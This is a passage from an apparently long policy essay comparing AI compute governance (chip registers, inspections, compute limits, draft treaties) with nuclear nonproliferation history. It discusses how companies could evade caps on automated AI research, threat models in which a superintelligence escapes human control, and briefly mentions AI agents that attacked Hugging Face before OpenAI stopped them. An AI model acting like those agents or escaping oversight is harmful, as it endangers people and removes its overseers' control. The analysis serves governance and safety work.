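Chips have a large advantage in the first row. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. A few governments could therefore see nearly every new chip where it is made. This advantage may not last. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 ways to control AI through its hardware, Ansari (2026) warns that the whole approach depends on this concentration and that China is investing heavily to end it.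 A register kept by the United States and its allies would also miss chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese companies.

The rule need not cover ordinary electronics. Belfield, citing the Sastry paper, says the best AI chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips. But one of these chips can be used to answer customers' questions and to run research agents on the same day.

The last row has no close nuclear parallel. Sastry and colleagues point out that instructions for building a bomb have often not been enough, because the builder still needs the material. But someone who obtains a model's weights can skip the training and run the model on far fewer chips than the training required.

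### From the factory to the data centre

A chip register would start at the factory. In Belfield's version, each of the best chips gets a unique identifier, and makers, sellers and owners report every transfer until the chip is destroyed. He thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would have to account for it, which would give every seller a reason to check its buyers.

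Owners would also declare their sites. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required American owners to report any data centre whose chips were linked by fast connections and capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Its threshold would have missed the roughly 6,000 chips that Anthropic's 30,000 research agents might occupy if they ran at a separate site.

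Inspectors would then pick identifiers at random and ask to see the chips. Counting is easier here than at a plutonium plant, because chips are separate items like sealed fuel assemblies and the books should balance exactly. If a share f of the registered chips is missing, the chance that n random checks reveal it is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of the registered chips were missing, checking 29 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. This works only for chips on the register. To catch unregistered production, Baker suggests putting sensors on chip-making machines, tracking factories' purchases of materials and monitoring what leaves the site. These measures would miss the millions of chips companies bought before any register existed, so the first inventory would rest partly on owners' declarations.

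Between visits, a server in a known place could send a chip a coded message and time the reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close. A slow reply does not prove that the chip has moved, but it gives inspectors a reason to check. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could cover the world for less than a million dollars over several years.

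Inspectors who find a chip where it should be still don't know what it has been computing. Yonadav Shavit, whose 2023 work Baker draws on, proposed having a chip's built-in software save occasional snapshots of the weights it is training and compute a fingerprint of each. Inspectors would sample some chips, ask the company to show a training run that would have produced those snapshots, and replay parts of it to check. Such records would be harder to falsify than a company's own logs. H100s already count the operations they perform, but the counters were designed for debugging and are not protected from whoever controls the chip's software.

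Ansari rated how ready each tool was in April 2026. The ratings are based on published work, not new tests, and where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious one.

| Tool | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and power records | Usable now |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Usable now |
| Legal limits on training compute, with companies reporting their own figures | Usable now |
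| Chip register | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant meters and training records on chips | Needs research and development |
| Chips that enforce a limit or stop without a licence | Needs research and development |
| Several governments jointly approving each large run by cryptographic key | Speculative |

A treaty between rivals would most need the tools that are least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that building metering into chips would take 18 months to four years, and that it would be another four years before enough of the world's chips had it. If the work started at the end of 2026, the meters would become widespread between 2032 and 2034. By comparison, the share of research that AI leads at Anthropic has been changing within months.

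### Limits on training compute

The register is meant to support a rule about how the chips are used, and most proposals use a limit on training compute. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the House version of the Sanders-Casar bill would impose its pause at the same threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a stricter early draft treaty, would have banned AI systems above 10²⁴ operations and regulated them from 10²¹.

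*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the limit into the hardware. Chips would stop when they reached a set number of operations, or would need a licence that expires, and a global register would track who owned them. The paper, which has one author from the campaign group PauseAI, calls this scheme a "Compute Pause Button". In one version of licensing that Ansari describes, a chip would drop to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence lapsed.

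None of the limits in force works like this. Ansari found that the EU and the United States both relied on companies' self-reported figures and had no independent way to check them.

### If 100,000 chips went missing

Suppose a company or government diverts 100,000 H100s to a secret site. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 35 per cent of that speed:

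daily output = 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 33 days. The site would pass the EU's threshold in just over three days and Miotti's in eight hours. To catch the run before it finished, an inspectorate would need to notice it within about a month, the same deadline the IAEA sets for separated plutonium. Unlike 8 kg of plutonium, which makes one bomb, the chips could be reused, completing 11 such runs a year until they wore out.

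In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated the global stock of chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and it had been growing more than threefold a year. A loss of 100,000 chips would be about 0.7 per cent of the January figure. If inspectors estimated chips in bulk with the 1 per cent uncertainty they accept for plutonium, the error would be 150,000 chips, which is larger than the loss. With a complete register, about 450 random checks would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. That is a small effort for a worldwide inspectorate, and it is the best argument for starting a register soon.

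A single hidden site would also need about 130 megawatts, not counting cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023, so there would have been few places to search. But a careful violator would divide the chips among smaller sites. Developers have trained modest models across continents over ordinary internet connections, and in one case the sites exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. Ansari reports that nobody knows whether this method can produce models that match the best ones.

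### A significant quantity that shrinks

The IAEA can keep using 8 kg because the physics of plutonium does not change. The compute needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling as researchers find better algorithms. In 2024 Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If h is the halving time in months, the compute needed after t months is:

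compute needed later = compute needed today × 2^(−t/h)

The table applies this over three years to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The 100,000 missing chips could train that model in 33 days.

| Halving time | Reduction after three years | Compute then needed | H100s needed for a 33-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 17,000 |
| 8 months | 23 times | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 4,400 |
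| 5 months | 150 times | 6.8 × 10²³ | 700 |

If plutonium behaved like this, the significant quantity would drop from 8 kg to about 350 grams in three years at the middle rate. Inspectors would need about 10,000 random checks instead of 450 to have the same 95 per cent chance of detecting that 4,400 of 15 million chips were missing, and more if the stock had grown. The run would also fall below the EU's threshold.

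These rates may be out of date, because Ho and colleagues measured progress before AI did much of the research. By Cotra's formula, the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic could mean that methods are improving 2.5 times as fast. The compute needed would then halve every three months or slightly longer, and fall by a factor of about 2,400 in three years. One company's benchmarks are too little evidence for that projection, and nobody has shown that such a pace could last. Still, the estimate suggests that a compute limit would weaken quickly without a limit on automated research. A ban that slowed automated research would make a compute limit last longer.

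The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the limit. Miotti's draft requires a review at least once a year for this reason. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel test models on a broad set of tasks and lower the limit whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. Each reduction would cover more universities and ordinary companies, though, and existing rules are under pressure to raise their limits. Belfield expects governments to raise their thresholds over time so that they cover only a few of the newest systems. That makes sense for a rule meant to supervise the leading developers, but a rule meant to keep a particular ability out of reach has to lower its limit as that ability requires less compute.

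Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls mostly delay the spread of an AI capability. Governments could use the delay to prepare, for instance by having the best-equipped developers build defences before weaker ones catch up. This is reasonable for cyberattacks or biological weapons, where defences may exist. It is less convincing for loss of control, because someone would first have to know how to control a self-improving system.

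### Research that stays below the limit

Even a perfectly enforced limit on training compute would not restrict most automated AI research, because research agents are already trained and their experiments are small. An experiment that occupies a server of eight H100s for a day uses about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations at the same 35 per cent. That is about 40,000 times less than the EU's threshold, and also below the lower of Miotti's two thresholds. A company could legally run tens of thousands of these experiments and apply what it learned to a final training run just under the limit.

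Limits on the connections between chips would not help either. One proposal would let chips exchange data quickly only within small fixed groups. This would hinder a giant training run, but agents and small experiments could run within a single group.

Regulators could add the small runs together. The 24,000 chips that Anthropic's agents might use for experiments would pass 10²⁵ operations in two weeks. A limit on a company's total experimental compute would therefore affect this kind of research, but a limit on each run would not. A limit on the total would also restrict human-designed experiments just as much, and would give the company an incentive to label experiments as product testing.

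A more direct limit would cap the chips a company uses to run models for its own research. At five agents per chip, a cap of 1,000 chips would allow 5,000 agents, a sixth of the number Anthropic reported. If better software fitted 20 agents on each chip, the same cap would allow 20,000, so this limit would also have to fall as methods improved. Inspectors would need to distinguish the company's own agents from its customers', which they cannot do by monitoring power or network traffic. A company might also evade the cap by running its agents through a customer's account or renting another developer's model. Ansari found no comprehensive framework in the literature for governing the compute that runs models, and expects the gap to become more urgent.

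Capping all of a company's chips would be the easiest rule to check and the closest to the Iran deal's limit on centrifuges. It would also be the most expensive, because the company would have to turn customers away to stop a small part of its work. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute controls are blunt and recommend saving them for dangers too large to fix afterwards. Supporters of a ban believe self-improvement is such a danger, but a cap on all chips would still mostly restrict harmless uses.

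Engineers may eventually be able to monitor chips more precisely. Petrie and colleagues have designed a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside an AI chip and record its work. In principle, this record could prove that the chip had not done a certain kind of computing. The design still needs years of development, and even then it might not distinguish AI agents doing research from those working for customers.

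For now, a company could divide its chips into research and customer zones, much as nuclear inspectors divide a plant into areas for accounting. A register would record each chip's zone, the company would block training runs in the customer zone, and inspectors would read the logs of everything in the research zone. The company could still run research agents among its customers' requests, but the agents' ideas would have to move into the research zone to be tested, and inspectors could monitor what crosses between zones. An idea can be a few lines of text that an employee retypes, so inspectors would still need to interview staff to find out which person or AI had designed an experiment.

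## Have these controls stopped the spread of nuclear weapons?

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists them as Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. By one research institute's count, they had a total of 12,241 warheads in January 2025.

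Fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than was forecast. This is the main reason to think nuclear controls are worth copying, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Kennedy was arguing for a test-ban treaty when he made his forecast, and he said the numbers would rise that far if such efforts failed. Forecasters of the time also tended to count the countries that could build a bomb and assume that most would want one. Inspections and limits on the fuel cycle may not be what held those countries back.

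### Who built bombs and who stopped

| Outcome | Countries |
|---|---|
| Have nuclear weapons | United States (1945), Russia (1949, as the Soviet Union), Britain (1952), France (1960), China (1964), Israel (late 1960s, never officially confirmed), India (1974), Pakistan (1980s, tested in 1998), North Korea (tested in 2006) |
| Built bombs and dismantled them | South Africa (six bombs, by 1991) |
| Gave up Soviet weapons left on their territory | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine (by 1996) |
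| Ended a weapons effort without building a bomb | Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya and others |
| Lost a programme through war or attack | Iraq (1991), Syria (2007) |
| Unresolved | Iran |

Six countries got the bomb after Kennedy spoke, four of them after the NPT took effect in 1970. Of those four, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and South Africa joined only after dismantling its bombs. North Korea is the only country that joined as a non-weapon state and later tested a weapon. Members have mostly kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons, but a government that wanted them could stay out of the treaty.

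Countries able to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel did not always build a bomb either. Of the 32 countries that Whitlark and Mehta list as having had this ability at some point, 27 had also had a weapons programme. Only ten countries have ever built a bomb, so about 17 had both the technology and the interest at some point but never built one.

### Why most countries stopped

Sweden's leaders decided that a bomb would cost too much and might make the country a target. South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for their defence, and it pressed them to stop their weapons programmes. Argentina and Brazil ended their secret nuclear work after elected governments replaced military rule, and then agreed to inspect each other. In these cases, a change in what the government wanted, or in what its protector would tolerate, seems to have mattered more than a shortage of nuclear material.

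Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, followed 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 and recorded whether each one explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. Countries in serious military rivalries were more likely to move through these stages, and those under a great power's protection were less likely. Getting richer raised the odds for poor countries but not for those that were already rich.

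Other researchers have studied whether foreign nuclear assistance spreads weapons. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that countries that received the most sensitive help, such as bomb designs or assistance with enrichment and reprocessing plants, were more likely to acquire weapons. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) concluded that even ordinary civilian nuclear cooperation raised the risk. Nicholas Miller disputed this in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), arguing that a civilian programme makes secret work easier to notice and leaves a country dependent on foreign suppliers, who can threaten to cut it off. Few countries have acquired weapons, so small changes in how researchers classify a country can alter these results. The finding about sensitive help is more convincing because it concerns the plants that make bomb material.

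The NPT's effect is hard to isolate because governments that did not want a bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this by using each country's record with other treaties to estimate how willing it was to join treaties in general. They found that NPT members were still less likely to pursue weapons than similar non-members. The correction may be incomplete, because a government that readily signs trade and human rights treaties may still want a bomb.

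Miller (2014) found a similar problem in judging sanctions. In the late 1970s the United States passed laws that cut off aid to countries importing enrichment or reprocessing technology without full safeguards. Miller argues that the threat mainly deterred countries that depended on American support, so they rarely started weapons programmes. The countries that started them anyway were already isolated and had less to lose, so the sanctions that governments actually imposed usually seemed to fail.

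Controls may also have slowed the countries that tried to build nuclear weapons. Hymans (2012) counted seven dedicated bomb projects launched before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of ten launched later, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, and they took about 17 years. He gives some credit to international pressure but blames most of the delay on bad management, because the later projects belonged largely to governments that bullied their scientists. Kemp (2014) is sceptical about export controls. He concluded from the history of centrifuge programmes that small teams with modest resources could build working centrifuges, in several cases without foreign help.

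Together, these studies suggest that fuel-cycle controls delayed and exposed weapons programmes, while security and politics largely decided whether a government wanted one. This is discouraging for AI, because many countries could do without a bomb if an ally would protect them, but an AI company wants automated research in order to compete, and neither it nor its government has an obvious substitute.

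### What Khan's network sold

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch firm that served the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, along with knowledge of which companies made the parts. Export rules covered finished centrifuges better than components, so Pakistan bought components one type at a time from European firms.

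From the late 1980s Khan's network sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A factory in Malaysia made parts and traders in Dubai shipped them on, so few governments could see more than a small part of an order. Suppliers had designed their controls for sales by governments, and a private network could get around them.

Libya, Khan's most ambitious customer, ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges and received a bomb design. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later Muammar Gaddafi's government gave up its nuclear weapons programme. Analysts disagree about how much the seizure influenced that decision, since Libya had already been under sanctions for years, had been negotiating with Britain and the United States, and had just seen the invasion of Iraq. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's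 president pardoned him.

The network shows that supply controls can fail for years without outsiders knowing how badly. The controls still slowed Libya, which had much of its equipment in crates and had not produced a useful amount of enriched uranium. Its engineers lacked the experience to assemble and run thousands of delicate machines. Lack of experience would be a much lower barrier for AI. Someone who stole the weights of an AI research agent would still need chips and some competent engineers, but the agent could supply much of the expertise.

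### North Korea walks out

North Korea tested whether these controls could be enforced. In 1993 it announced that it would withdraw from the NPT, but it suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making bomb material.

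The freeze lasted eight years under IAEA monitoring. North Korea also stopped work on two larger reactors that could have produced dozens of bombs' worth of plutonium a year, and never finished them. But in 2002 American officials accused it of secretly working on enrichment, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003.

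The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The Council did not impose sanctions. China, a permanent member with a veto, preferred negotiations, and the United States was about to invade Iraq. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later.

North Korea had announced what it was doing, so detection took no time, and its first test came 45 months after its withdrawal. Governments had warning but did not agree on a response strong enough to stop it. The IAEA could not act for them. As Wasil and colleagues explain, it can report a violation, but only the Security Council can order sanctions or military action, and each country must then carry out the sanctions itself. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, and in September 2026, 20 years after the test, the *EU Statement on Agenda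 item 6* (2026) was still addressing the agency's board about safeguards there.

### Iran from 2002 to the 2015 deal

Iran's case is the most relevant to a rule that permits a dangerous activity under inspection. In 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed secret nuclear sites, including a large enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. The IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran denies ever seeking a bomb.

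The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. Iran had begun enriching uranium in the meantime, and it kept adding centrifuges over the next few years despite further resolutions. But sanctions hurt its economy and helped persuade it to accept the limits of the 2015 deal.

The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran continued to comply at first, then began exceeding the limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and cut off the agency's access to its centrifuge workshops, and soon afterwards it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

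Inspections were working when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, so better verification would not have saved it. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if one leading power could withdraw after an election. If it did, its rivals would have disclosed their research for nothing.

### The 60 per cent stock and the bombing

Inspectors measured Iran's uranium as it accumulated. By 13 June 2025 the stock enriched to 60 per cent had reached 440.9 kg, of which they had verified 432.9 kg, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). With further enrichment, it was enough for ten bombs. Iran is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have produced and accumulated uranium enriched to that level. The treaty sets no limit on enrichment level, so inspectors could report the growing danger but had no power to stop it.

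On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board formally found Iran in non-compliance because the country had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully with the agency over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran.

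The strikes set back Iran's ability to make more bomb material by destroying or badly damaging its known enrichment plants. Iranian officials later said that the country was no longer enriching uranium, but its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Before the attacks, the IAEA had inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. Afterwards, nobody outside Iran could say with confidence where the uranium was.

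An earlier attack should make people cautious about counting this as a success. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found that after Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq's leaders committed more firmly to a secret weapons programme. They turned to enrichment and built the calutrons that inspectors found a decade later.

### Sanctions come back, inspectors do not

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal had planned for a slow or divided Security Council. Under the "snapback" clause, a country in the deal could bring back the old UN sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, after Iran had refused direct talks with the United States and had not accounted for its stock of enriched uranium. The sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China rejected the procedure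 as invalid. Iran declared in October that the deal and all its limits had ended.

| Alarm | UN sanctions | Delay | What Iran or North Korea did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's secret sites become public, August 2002 | December 2006 | 52 months | Iran began enriching |
| North Korea announces its exit, January 2003 | October 2006 | 45 months | North Korea tested a bomb |
| IAEA board finds Iran in non-compliance, June 2025 | September 2025, by snapback | 3 months | Iran suspended cooperation after the bombing |

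The automatic clause was much faster than an ordinary Council decision. An AI agreement could use a similar clause, for example one that suspends chip exports to a violator unless the members vote to continue them. It would need to be at least as fast, because a violator that went unchecked for 45 months while advancing at twice the normal pace would make seven and a half years' worth of normal AI progress.

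The quick return of sanctions did not restore the inspections. Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 how inspections would resume, but Iran stopped carrying out the agreement after the sanctions returned and formally ended it in November. In February 2026 the agency used satellite images to observe regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the site, but Iran refused. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, starting a war that was still unresolved in November 2026.

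In June the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, predicted that inspectors would return to the enrichment sites under an interim agreement between Washington and Tehran (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026). They did not return, and on 9 September the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which can both veto new sanctions, voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the vote "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

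In his report of 13 November, Grossi says the IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that inspectors have also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of uranium at lower enrichment. They visited the Bushehr power station in September but none of the bombed sites. They also do not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand access to the attacked sites unless it condemned the strikes. Members of parliament have drafted bills to leave the NPT, but the foreign ministry says the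 government has not decided to do so, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*.

Iran has an obvious interest in blaming others for its refusal to cooperate, and it had failed to explain the undeclared material long before the bombing. But its fear that inspections could help its enemies is still a serious problem for safeguards. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks, and military action has twice followed IAEA findings. In November the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, and Iran said the offer could draw inspectors into spying. An AI inspectorate would have a list of its members' data centres and know which ones did the most advanced research. A government that expected a rival to sabotage those sites would have a strong reason to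 keep inspectors out.

### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's members hold a conference about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. The latest conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to end without a final document. The last one was adopted in 2010.

Accounts differ on why the 11th NPT Review Conference ended without a final document. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) blames a deadlock over Iran and argues that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (Jiji Press, 2026) cites disagreement about disarmament. *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that the conference's president did not say who had blocked the text.

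Diplomats had already weakened the draft final document by removing a reference to Iran's non-compliance, an expression of concern about North Korea's weapons, and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a replacement for New START, which expired in February. The remaining sentence, that Iran must never develop nuclear weapons, stayed in brackets to mark disagreement. The treaty remains in force without a final document, and safeguards agreements do not depend on one. But the members can no longer agree even on how to describe the main violations, which makes a joint response to the next violation less likely.

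### If one failure is enough

The NPT still restrains other countries even though North Korea got the bomb. When a system can survive such failures, even imperfect controls are useful, because each year of delay gives a government time to change its mind or lose power, as happened in Argentina and Brazil. Delaying automated AI research would be less likely to lead to its abandonment, since the commercial reasons for doing it would remain. The delay would help mainly if researchers used the time to learn how to control more capable systems.

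Some supporters of an AI ban think that even one failure would be too many. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would escape human control and kill everyone. If they are right, the nuclear record is alarming. Four countries acquired the bomb in the 56 years after the NPT took effect, a rate of one every 14 years. If failures came at random at that rate, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be:

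e^(−10 × 4/56) ≈ 49 per cent

Counting only North Korea, the one member that broke out, raises the chance to 84 per cent. The lower figure is more relevant to AI, because a superintelligence built outside the treaty would be just as dangerous. Neither figure is a forecast, since building a bomb and automating AI research are very different tasks.

Not everyone agrees that the first superintelligence would be uncontainable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect advanced AI to spread through society over decades and think people can keep control of it with familiar methods such as auditing, monitoring and fail-safes. Others accept the danger but doubt that one system would gain a decisive lead over its rivals, which might then help to contain it. OpenAI did stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but those agents were far from superintelligent, so the incident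 doesn't show whether a superintelligence could be contained. An AI control that worked as well as the NPT would be a considerable achievement if the sceptics are right, but would probably only postpone the disaster if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

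## What agreement could follow this model, and would the leading powers accept it?

The NPT has survived several failures, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, an AI treaty would have to work without a single one. Researchers at their institute have drafted possible terms for such a treaty, which follow prohibition, the strictest of the four nuclear models. Others have proposed AI versions of the remaining three, which are permission under inspection, international ownership and denial of supplies. Any of these agreements would have to bind companies in the United States and China, two countries that full nuclear safeguards have never covered.

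### Licences, a shared laboratory and withheld chips

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country would need a regulator that held its AI developers to agreed minimum standards. Members would refuse to import goods that rely on AI developed in uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. In civil aviation, an international body similarly audits national regulators and leaves them to inspect the airlines.

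If this system were applied to automated research, a company could use AI agents up to a licensed limit while its own government's inspectors read the logs. The international body would check only that those inspectors were doing their job, so no foreigner would need to see a company's code. That would make the system easier to join but harder to trust. American officials who doubted a Chinese company's account of its research would probably doubt the Chinese regulator too, and Chinese officials would have the same doubts about an American regulator.

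The closest AI proposal to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). It would give one institution, supported by its member states, the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. Members would ban such work everywhere else but leave narrower systems alone. As with enrichment plants under the 1946 plan, an inspector who found banned work would not have to prove what its owner intended. But the paper sets aside whether governments would agree, which is where the 1946 plan failed. Having a single laboratory would also remove the pressure to race and give its staff more time to be careful, but self-improvement would not be safe unless they knew how to control what they built.

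The United States already denies supplies to China on its own terms. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The best chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China is trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind.

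These controls protect an American lead and have little to do with automated research, which American companies may do without limit. They also offer China nothing in return for restraint. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let a country earn chips by complying with common rules. That offer would have been worth more before Chinese companies started looking for substitutes.

### The fullest draft of a ban

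The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has long argued that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four members of its technical governance team, contains a draft treaty of 15 articles with commentary on each. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, potentially for decades.

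The draft partly specifies what "until" means. World leaders might lift the restrictions once researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. The draft also calls for strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to do the development. These conditions still leave much to judgement, but they are more specific than those in the 2026 statements calling for a limit.

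An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and could change the limits for 30 days in an emergency, after which the council would have to approve the change. The limits on training are these:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developer submits its code and data, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
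| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, apart from exceptions such as self-driving cars and medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

The upper limit is slightly below the amount of compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models already above the limit, and people could go on using those models. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they chose compute as a substitute.

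Owners would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites, where inspectors could monitor them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Running at half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The rule would therefore let people train small models in private but make a forbidden training run impractically slow.

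These limits, like others on training compute, would barely affect automated research. On the same assumptions, an experiment that keeps eight H100s busy for a day uses about a fifteenth of the lower threshold. At five agents per chip, 16 undeclared H100s could run 80 research agents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous research.

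In 2025 the authors could leave this problem for later, because the models of the time did not seem capable of advancing AI much by themselves. A year later Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering. The authors had warned that if governments waited until AI could automate a substantial part of AI development, they would need more intrusive controls, covering the running of models as well as their training. A government that adopted the draft in 2027 would probably need an extra article for this.

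### Which research would be illegal

Article VIII forbids or restricts research according to its subject. It would apply whether people or AI systems did the work, so it is broader than a ban on self-improvement. The restricted subjects are:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or drastically cheaper to develop
- ways to train a model across many scattered sites, or to evade the compute limits
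- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would sort this research into a "controlled" class, which governments would monitor, and a "banned" class. Countries would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

The authors say they dislike restricting research and see no alternative. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, on the estimate they use. At that rate, the 16 chips that need two years for a forbidden run today could match its result five years later in:

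730 days / 3⁵ ≈ 3 days

Without a limit on research, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Progress can also jump without warning, and a different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

A version on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further. Its Article VIII restricts any improvement in the efficiency of developing, deploying or using frontier AI, and all research into AI paradigms other than machine learning. Read literally, it could cover a bank's attempt to run its chatbot on fewer chips. The paper's narrower wording would be easier to defend in a parliament, but it depends on words such as "significantly" and "dramatically", which officials and companies would interpret in different ways.

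The line between general and specific research is also hard to maintain. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, came from a 2017 Google paper about machine translation, which sounds like a specific application. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of progress. Safety research can cross the line too. Researchers who wanted models to follow human wishes helped develop the training method that later made ChatGPT useful enough to sell.

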